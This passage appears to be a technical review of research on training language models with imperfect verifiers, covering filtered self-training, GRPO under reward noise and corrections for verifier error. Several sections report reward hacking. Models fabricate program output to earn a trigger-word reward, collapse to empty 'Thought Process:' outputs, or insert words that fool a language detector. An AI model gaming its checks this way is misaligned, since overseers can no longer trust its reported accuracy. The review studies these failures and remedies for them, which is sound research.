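Yi and colleagues confirmed the convergence in a 60-round simulation with a biased verifier. Their two experiments with neural networks support the early gains more clearly than the later drift. In one, they trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its images that a second network, the verifier, rated most realistic. They scored the images by Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of the statistical difference between generated and real images, where lower is better. The best retrained model scored 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained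 on all 60,000 real images. The strongest verifier had also been trained on all 60,000, so retraining gave the generator information it had lacked. With weaker verifiers, the improvement stopped sooner or reversed.

In the other experiment, SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, summarized news articles for 15 rounds, each time training on the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Its word-overlap score rose at first and then levelled off, while a model trained on unfiltered summaries did not improve. As in the single-round experiment by Feng and colleagues, the filter and the final test used the same measure, so the experiment couldn't reveal a bias in the verifier. Summaries that shared more words with the human-written ones without being more accurate would score higher on both.

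### Errors that the training never corrects

A developer can also use the rejected outputs by replacing them with answers from a stronger model and training on the replacements. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* analyses this arrangement for systems in which a small "student" model answers most questions and a verifier checks each answer before it reaches the user. When the verifier rejects an answer, a stronger "teacher" model answers instead, and the student trains on the teacher's answer. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, that answer goes to the user and never becomes a training example.

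Let q be the share of the student's answers that are wrong and β the verifier's FPR. The errors then divide into a detectable part, d = q(1 − β), and a blind part, b = qβ. The paper models each round by

d_next = (1 − c) · d

b_next = b − γ · (d − d_next) + α · b

where c is the share of detectable errors that training removes. The number γ measures how far this improvement carries over to the blind errors, since learning to fix visible mistakes may also fix some invisible ones. If the developer trains on accepted answers as well, α measures how much this reinforces the blind errors. Otherwise α is zero.

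Without carry-over or reinforcement, b never changes. If the teacher is always right, the users' error rate stays at qβ, and training only reduces how often the system needs the teacher. With carry-over, the error rate falls by γ times the initial detectable errors and then stops falling. With reinforcement, the blind errors can grow from round to round. The equation has them growing without limit, but a share of answers cannot exceed 1, so the equation can describe only a limited number of rounds.

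Filtered self-training leaves a larger share of errors without a teacher than with one, because it discards the rejected answers instead of correcting them. Suppose 43.8% of answers are wrong, and the verifier accepts 76.4% of those along with every correct answer. The wrong answers it accepts, called blind errors, are then 33.5% of all answers. If a teacher replaces the rejected answers with correct ones, the users' error rate is 33.5%. If the developer discards them, blind errors make up 37.3% of the answers that remain.

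The paper tests the equations in a simulation with the same starting values. The student is a simple classifier that sorts points into ten classes, and the verifier accepts everything in one fixed region of the input space. The table shows the users' error rate after eight rounds, averaged over 20 runs.

| Training | Users' error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 33.4% |
| Teacher's corrections only | 24.9% |
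| Corrections and accepted answers | 29.6% |
| Perfect verifier, training on all answers | 0% |

Training on accepted answers gave a worse result than training on corrections alone, but a better one than no training. The reinforcement slowed the improvement without reversing it, so accepted errors did not grow from round to round here. The equations fit the result for corrections if γ is 0.83, but that value was calculated from the same result, so the fit doesn't test the equations. The verifier's blind region was fixed by design, so the corrections could never reach some errors. The errors a real verifier misses can change as the student's answers change.

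Two remedies helped in the simulation. Using four verifiers with independent blind regions, and rejecting an answer if any one of them rejected it, lowered the error rate from 25% to 14% but required four times as many checks. Checking a random 40% of answers against the truth, then training on the errors this revealed, lowered the rate only to 22%, mostly because many of these checks fell on answers outside the blind region.

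The student got worse when the researchers ran the corrective loop on GSM8K with real language models, using Qwen2.5-7B as the student and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Users' true error rate varied between 14% and 32% over the rounds, compared with about 13% for an untrained student, while the verifier's estimate stayed near 3%. A smaller student and students with other teachers also got worse. Continued training on corrections to the hardest problems eventually broke the students' output format.

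The corrective loop never trained on accepted answers, so this failure is not evidence that accepted errors accumulate. It does show that a verifier's estimate may be a poor measure of a model's real accuracy. A verifier with fixed errors will approve any answer it has already accepted, just as tests do when they both select and score programs. Its estimate therefore can't replace a sample of answers checked independently for correctness. The experiment used one training run per setting, but the gap between 3% and at least 14% is probably too large for run-to-run variation to explain.

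### Slower gains with a perfect verifier

Repeated self-training often brings less improvement in each round, which can happen even if errors don't accumulate. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that check their own outputs and found that the gain available from this self-verification vanished within a few rounds. Verifier errors that stay the same from round to round would have this effect, because the filter stops helping once it has removed every mistake it can detect. Gains can vanish without any loss of accuracy, and they can also shrink when the verifier makes no mistakes.

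Strozzi tested that case with small programs that transform text, such as turning a full name into initials. Qwen3-4B had to infer each program from examples of its inputs and outputs, without help from a stronger model. An interpreter ran each program the model wrote and checked that the output matched the expected text exactly. In each round, a new model was trained only on programs that gave the right output on both the examples shown and held-out examples.

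Coverage with eight samples rose in both rounds but by less in the second. The figures are averages over four independent training runs.

| Tasks | Gain in round 1 (points) | Gain in round 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| Hard | 5.1 | 2.8 |

Strozzi attributes this slowdown to a shrinking supply of tasks that the model can solve but doesn't yet solve reliably, and verifier errors are an unlikely cause. A filter can only make solutions more common if the model already produces them. In the formula for repeated filtering, an output that starts at a share of zero stays there in every round.

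A comparison at larger sample sizes supports this explanation. In one run, after two rounds of training, the model solved 53.0% of the easy tasks with eight samples, while the starting model solved 46.0%. With 64 samples the order reversed, and the starting model solved 68.0% while the trained model solved 61.5%. The same reversal occurred on the hard tasks and in all four training runs. Training had made common solutions more common and some rare ones rarer, so later rounds had fewer new solutions to learn from.

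With 64 samples, the starting model wrote a program that fitted the two given examples on 79.0% of the easy tasks, but wrote a correct program on only 68.0%. On the 11% that make up the difference, every program that fitted the examples was wrong. If Strozzi had filtered on the two examples alone, these tasks would have added only false positives to the training data.

The experiment shows that self-training can slow down for a reason other than a faulty verifier, but it covered only two rounds, one model and one kind of task, so it can't establish how self-training slows down in general. Continued improvement doesn't prove that a verifier is good, either. Under the strict launch check for generated games, the rate of clean launches kept rising over three rounds, even though the check also accepted projects unrelated to their descriptions.

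### Falling accuracy in real training

Rao and colleagues observed a decline in measured accuracy, which is stronger evidence than a slowdown. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO for four rounds, sampling 16 solutions per problem in each round. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth. They attribute the decline to false positives, arguing that a better model with 16 attempts finds more solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

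The human graders compared problems of different difficulty, not solutions from successive rounds, so their grading doesn't test this explanation directly. The decline is also small, and sampling more solutions changed the model more, because training on rare solutions forces a larger change. On a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, the model trained with 16 samples per problem differed from the original by 0.0071, compared with 0.0031 for one trained with two. A larger change could lower accuracy even if every accepted solution were correct.

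In another experiment, they introduced verifier errors on purpose by replacing 20% of the answers in the key with "0". For those problems, the check accepted wrong solutions that ended in 0 and rejected correct ones. The table gives average accuracy after each round and how often the model found a solution that matched a false answer.

| Samples per problem | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Matches with false answers |
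|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| 16 | 19.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 19.1% | 28.1% |

With 16 samples, accuracy rose for three rounds and then fell, much as in the invented example with convincing errors. The model that sampled only twice matched far fewer false answers but lost far more accuracy, so accepted errors alone can't explain both results. Rao and colleagues attribute the larger loss to a lack of useful training pairs, which the false answers made worse by turning correct solutions into rejected ones.

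The researchers' own method, PACE, avoided the decline in both settings. It samples two solutions, and if both fail, it gives the model the correct answer and has it rewrite one of them. It then removes the final answer and keeps the reasoning only if the model can use it to reach the answer again. With the original answer key, accuracy rose from 19.8% after the first round to 22.2% after the fourth. With the corrupted key, it rose from 18.3% to 20.4%. These results are consistent with false positives having caused the decline, but PACE also changes the number and type of training pairs, and its models stayed closer to the original.

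Accuracy did not decline in other repeated runs. In the five-round experiment on MATH-500 that filtered solutions by their final answer, it ended slightly above its starting point, and accuracy fell only when solutions were not filtered. But we can't tell from accuracy whether flawed reasoning became more common, because the benchmark counts any solution with the right final answer as correct.

To test whether accepted errors compound, researchers would need to train two copies of a model on the same problems for the same number of rounds, one with an imperfect verifier and one with an exact one. Using the same number of accepted solutions per problem for both copies would keep the amount and difficulty of the data from affecting the result. In every round, researchers would also need to label a fresh sample of outputs without using the imperfect verifier, then compute that verifier's TPR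 and FPR from the labels. If the FPR rose and the model trained with the imperfect verifier fell further behind the other each round, accumulating errors would be the likely cause. For reinforcement learning, where the verifier's rewards change the model continuously, *Checking the Checkers* recommends a more modest test that measures both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

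## Reinforcement learning when the reward is sometimes wrong

A filter discards the outputs that the verifier rejects, whereas reinforcement learning also trains the model to avoid them. The updated model then generates new outputs, and the cycle repeats hundreds of times.

GRPO, the method Zhou and colleagues used for their reinforcement learning runs, compares each output with the others in its group. An output's advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

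advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose all eight programs in a group are correct, but the verifier rejects one. Each accepted program has an advantage of 0.38, and the rejected one has an advantage of −2.65. Training therefore pushes against this correct program seven times as strongly as it pushes toward each of the others.

As in repeated filtering, the verifier's false positive rate (FPR) can rise during training even though the verifier hasn't changed, because wrong outputs that earn rewards become more common.

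### An equation for the direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rate or Fate?* that verifier errors usually change how fast a model learns but not its final accuracy. They analyze GRPO on a single problem that the model answers correctly with probability p. The verifier errs independently on each output, passing every correct one with probability TPR (the true positive rate) and every wrong one with probability FPR (the false positive rate), regardless of content.

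The average reward is therefore TPR for a correct output and FPR for a wrong one. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ = √(s(1 − s)), where s is the probability that an output passes. On average, the advantage of a correct output exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, where J is the Youden index, TPR − FPR. In terms of the base rate p, the equation for learning is

dp/dt = η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

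where t is training time and η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice. It enters once because the model learns from the contrast between correct and wrong outputs, which is weak when one kind is rare, and again because a probability near 0 or 1 changes slowly.

If p is strictly between 0 and 1, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is positive, accuracy rises toward 100%.
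- If J is zero, accuracy changes only by chance.
- If J is negative, accuracy falls toward zero.

A single round of filtering also helps exactly when J is positive, but the gain may be tiny. In the reinforcement learning setting considered here, any positive J eventually leads to perfect accuracy.

Rad and colleagues estimate that a verifier with a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training time. Solving their equation shows that the delay also depends on the kind of error. The table gives the training time for a model that starts at 20% accuracy, as a multiple of the time it would need with a perfect verifier. J is 0.5 in both columns.

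| Accuracy reached | Verifier accepts half of wrong outputs | Verifier rejects half of correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 1.5 | 5.0 |

False positives slow learning more than false negatives do at first, when most outputs are wrong. False negatives slow it more near the end, because many outputs are still rejected even when the model is almost always right. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the verifier never rejects correct outputs, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does.

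Training runs have a limited budget, so slower learning usually means lower final accuracy. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks for two passes through the data, with artificial verifier errors. As predicted, accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But *Checking the Checkers* reports that accuracy at a J of 0.3 reached only 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors. False positives did more harm, which fits the equation because accuracy was low throughout. Zhou and colleagues' GRPO runs at an equal Youden index did not settle which error does more harm, and the equation suggests that the answer changes during training.

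The prediction of perfect accuracy depends on several assumptions. The model must already produce a correct output occasionally, because training cannot raise a probability of zero. The prediction also assumes that each problem has its own probabilities, so a habit that earns rewards on one problem doesn't spread to others. Most importantly, J must stay positive. Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to drift and say that the equation gives the direction of learning at each moment. If the rates do drift, a positive J at the start doesn't guarantee the final result.

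### Noise that changes at every check

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* measured how much noise GRPO tolerates in practice. Its main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on 374 MBPP tasks, with 16 programs per group and a reward equal to the share of tests passed. Each time a task came up, the researchers swapped passes and failures on every test for the whole group with a set probability. The table shows the average reward on 90 validation tasks late in training, scored without noise, with three to six runs per noise rate.

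| Noise rate | Average reward | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 |

Other papers cite an earlier version of this work for the claim that noise of up to 15% lowers performance by at most two points. The revised version reports smaller average losses but does not claim that any level of noise is safe, because its estimates are imprecise. At 20% noise, the 95% interval ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

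Training tolerates this noise because most updates still push in the right direction. Reversing all the rewards in a group exactly reverses the advantages, so at a noise rate of 20%, four updates in five push in the right direction and one pushes equally hard in the wrong one. On average, this leaves 60% of the original signal, which matches J (1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6). At 50%, the test results carry no information, but the model could still learn to present its code properly because a penalty for leaving out the code block was never reversed.

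Reversing the results of whole groups is unusually mild noise. When the researchers reversed the results of individual programs at a rate of 10%, the final reward was 0.863, compared with 0.883 for whole groups and 0.884 without noise. Reversing individual test results gave 0.852. These comparisons rest on few runs, but independent errors can change how programs in a group rank against each other, whereas a full reversal only flips the sign of every comparison.

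The researchers also tried 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, each between 5% and 50%. The highest reward during training ranged from 0.906 at low rates to 0.781 when both were 50%. It was 0.878 with a false positive rate of 50% and a false negative rate of 5%, and 0.896 with the two rates swapped, which suggests that false positives do more harm.

The design can't support that conclusion. For each group, one random draw decided whether to turn all passes into failures, and another decided whether to turn all failures into passes. If only one of these happened, every program got the same reward and the model learned nothing about correctness from the group. If both happened, the advantages were reversed. Swapping the false positive and false negative rates doesn't change how often either outcome occurs, so differences between swapped pairs mostly reflect chance. Another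 pair shows the opposite difference, with 0.886 for a false positive rate of 50% and a false negative rate of 15%, and 0.860 for the reverse. The researchers used the same random seed for every combination, so a difference of two or three points means little.

Models also differ in how much reward noise they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment on training with reversed rewards. When the rewards were reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

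### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Real verifiers often make the same mistake on every output with a certain feature. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors systematic and compares them with random errors, whose probability depends only on whether the output is correct. A model can learn to produce or avoid the feature that causes a systematic error, but it can't learn to trigger a random one.

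The researchers chose a task with exact answers, adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, so they could introduce each error separately. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, then tested them on 500 new problems.

| Verifier | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
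| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when the verifier rejected a random half of its correct answers. Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every output then earned the full reward, so the reward no longer favored more precise calculation and the model's accuracy stopped improving.

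The two trigger words had different effects because the models associated them with different ways of answering. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and usually solved the problem correctly. Models rewarded for "python" wrote code, didn't run it, and made up its output. Training reinforced the whole style of answer in which "python" already appeared, even though the models could have added the word to an ordinary solution.

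Egashira and colleagues studied this association by measuring each trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would have under an exact verifier. A negative value means these outputs are worse than the others on average. They then trained OLMo with about 60 three-token phrases as triggers, one per run. Common phrases with a negative value led to collapse, while phrases with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value mostly did no harm, because they became even rarer as the model learned to solve the problems.

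Two phrases with nearly the same conditional advantage show how much frequency matters. "Let me verify" had a conditional advantage of −0.14 and appeared in 5.9% of the untrained model's outputs. The model trained with this trigger still reached about 89% accuracy. "Reason step by" had a conditional advantage of −0.13 but appeared in 12.8% of outputs. The model trained with this trigger ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering, and its accuracy fell to about 2%. The exact results are uncertain because each phrase had a single run.

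Error rates measured before training can rank verifiers in the wrong order. In one experiment, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. This was almost all correct answers at first, so J started close to zero. Both models still learned, after a delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its text. When the word "python" triggered the verifier's errors instead, J was high at first because few outputs contained the word, yet accuracy collapsed. Accepting approximate answers only above or only below the correct value, which halved the accepted range, also lowered the initial FPR but gave worse results, probably because it rewarded errors in one direction.

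Systematic false negatives were less harmful because the model could earn more reward by giving the same correct answer in another form. But if a verifier rejects every answer to a certain kind of question, changing the form doesn't help, and the model learns nothing from those questions.

The results also depend on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty verifier had no effect on it. The main pattern of delays, plateaus and collapse appeared in three repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but all the experiments used one arithmetic task with errors the researchers designed.

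Similar collapses have occurred with real verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* cites a run in which a language-model judge tended to accept answers with a certain kind of opening, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" with no answer. In another experiment with a judge, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly to empty outputs.

### Why accuracy can approach 100% or stop at a ceiling

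Rad and colleagues predict that reinforcement learning reaches perfect accuracy for any positive J, while the ROC analysis by Dorner and colleagues puts the ceiling for selection with the same verifier below 100%. The results are compatible because selection checks each output once, while reinforcement learning keeps checking new outputs of the same kind.

If the verifier makes fresh errors each time it checks an answer, a wrong answer that gets a reward by luck will probably fail the check the next time the model writes it, so the share of correct answers keeps growing, as it does under repeated filtering.

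Now suppose the verifier always gives the same output the same verdict. Out of every 100 outputs from the untrained model, 18 are correct and pass, 8 are wrong and pass, and 74 fail. Training gradually removes the 74, so the TPR and the FPR both rise toward 100%. J stays positive, as Rad and colleagues require, but it falls toward zero as the wrong outputs that the verifier can detect disappear, and learning stops. If the remaining outputs keep their original ratio of 18 to 8, accuracy ends at 69%, the precision of the filter.

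Reinforcement learning can leave accuracy below the filter's precision. Dorner and colleagues proved that reward training approaches rejection sampling, but their proof covers the best policy under a small penalty for moving away from the original model. GRPO often runs without such a penalty, and in Rad and colleagues' model, training concentrates probability on the most common rewarded way of answering, even if it is wrong. The "python" runs are an extreme case. Few of the untrained model's outputs contained the word, so rejection sampling with the same verifier would have returned mostly correct answers, whereas training made outputs with the word the norm.

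A trigger that works only some of the time is less dangerous. When the verifier accepted wrong outputs containing "python" with 80% probability, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model learned to exploit the error, probably because outputs that exploit it are nearly always wrong and so earn an average reward of about 0.5. Trying to solve the problems earns more than that once the model gets over half of them right.

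### Weak tests that models already pass

Ordinary unit tests have fixed errors too, but a wrong program that passes one task's tests usually doesn't help the model on another task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested whether such errors harm training. It trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks in two ways, with five runs each. In one, a program earned a reward if it passed the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. The paper then evaluated both versions with the extra tests on 292 held-out tasks.

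After 400 steps, the model trained with the original tests was 0.20 points less accurate. With 95% confidence, the loss was below 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit set in advance. But training had improved accuracy by only about two points, and a loss of 0.75 would be more than a third of that gain, so the experiment does not rule out a substantial reduction in what the model learned.

False positives made up about 15% of the rewarded programs both early in training and at the end. In repeats of the experiment, this share fell slightly with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and showed no clear change with Llama-3.2-1B. Runs of 800 steps with these two models also found no increase, though the test with Llama could have missed a moderate one. Fixed errors should produce a constant share when wrong and correct programs earn the same reward. Fresh errors should have made the share fall as training progressed.

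Many of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were not wrong. Some failed because an extra test was faulty, used invalid input or timed out. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests in the Qwen runs confirmed real bugs in 47.6%, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The estimate was 69% under the first set of audit rules but fell as reviewers found more faults in the extra tests. The share was 45% for DeepSeek-Coder and 63% for Llama.

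The models had not learned these bugs from the rewards. The researchers chose 11 frequent errors and sampled new programs from the untrained models. Among these programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, 9 of the 11 errors were at least as common as they were during training. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model hadn't settled on one trick for passing the tests.

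This helps explain why weak tests did little damage while rewarding the word "python" caused a collapse. The word earned a reward on every problem, so each reward reinforced a habit that worked on all of them. The bugs that MBPP's tests miss vary from task to task, which leaves the model little to generalize. The experiment can't rule out that a larger model, or one trained for longer, would find a shared pattern, such as ignoring unusual inputs.

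A check before training can predict which tasks will reward wrong programs. The researchers sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated the share that failed the extra tests among those that passed the original ones. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives during training. On tasks where the check had found a weakness, 46% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Developers could use the check to decide which tests to repair first.

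### Correcting the reward

If a developer knows the verifier's error rates, it is possible to adjust the rewards for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections. Their backward correction replaces each verdict, which is 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, with

corrected reward = (verdict − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

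With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, an accepted output receives a reward of 1.125 and a rejected one receives −0.125. A correct output then averages 0.9 · 1.125 − 0.1 · 0.125 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 · 1.125 − 0.9 · 0.125 = 0, the same averages as with a perfect verifier. The method requires knowing both error rates, and because it divides by J, it greatly magnifies random variation when the verifier is only slightly better than chance.

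The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It weights the update for an accepted output by 1 − TPR and the update for a rejected one by −TPR, which gives 0.1 and −0.9 in the same example. The average weight is 0 for a correct output and −J for a wrong one. On average, training therefore makes wrong outputs less likely, which raises the total probability of correct ones.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. Suppose the main verifier accepts 600 answers and rejects 400, and the language model overturns 15 of 100 sampled rejections. This implies about 60 false negatives among the 400, so the estimated rate is 60 out of 660 correct answers, or 9%. The calculation treats all 600 accepted answers as correct, which is reasonable for strict answer checkers but not for lenient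 judges. It also counts the language model's false positives as false negatives of the main verifier.

Applying the backward correction to the rewards before GRPO computes advantages would have no effect, because the correction subtracts one constant and divides by another, and GRPO's normalization cancels both steps. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in the update instead of the usual advantages. They report that both corrections improved mathematical reasoning under artificial and real verifier errors, and that the forward correction was more stable when errors were frequent.

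In theory, learning can move in the right direction without a correction for random errors. If J is positive and GRPO's normalization is not used, these errors only multiply the average update by J. Egashira and colleagues therefore describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. It can still help within a fixed training budget, but it mainly addresses errors that slow learning.

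Both formulas assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic errors violate this assumption. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the error rates as averages. They report that the corrections still helped in tests with less regular noise. A trigger like "python" would be harder to handle. The FPR it causes is almost zero at first, so the correction changes little. Once the model uses the trigger in every output, J is zero and the backward formula divides by zero.

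As another remedy, Egashira and colleagues tried using an exact verifier on some training steps. When they used it once every ten steps, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. With "python" as the trigger, accuracy still collapsed at that frequency, and preventing the collapse took an exact check on every second step. In most of these runs, the model kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so the model learned only on the steps that used the exact verifier.
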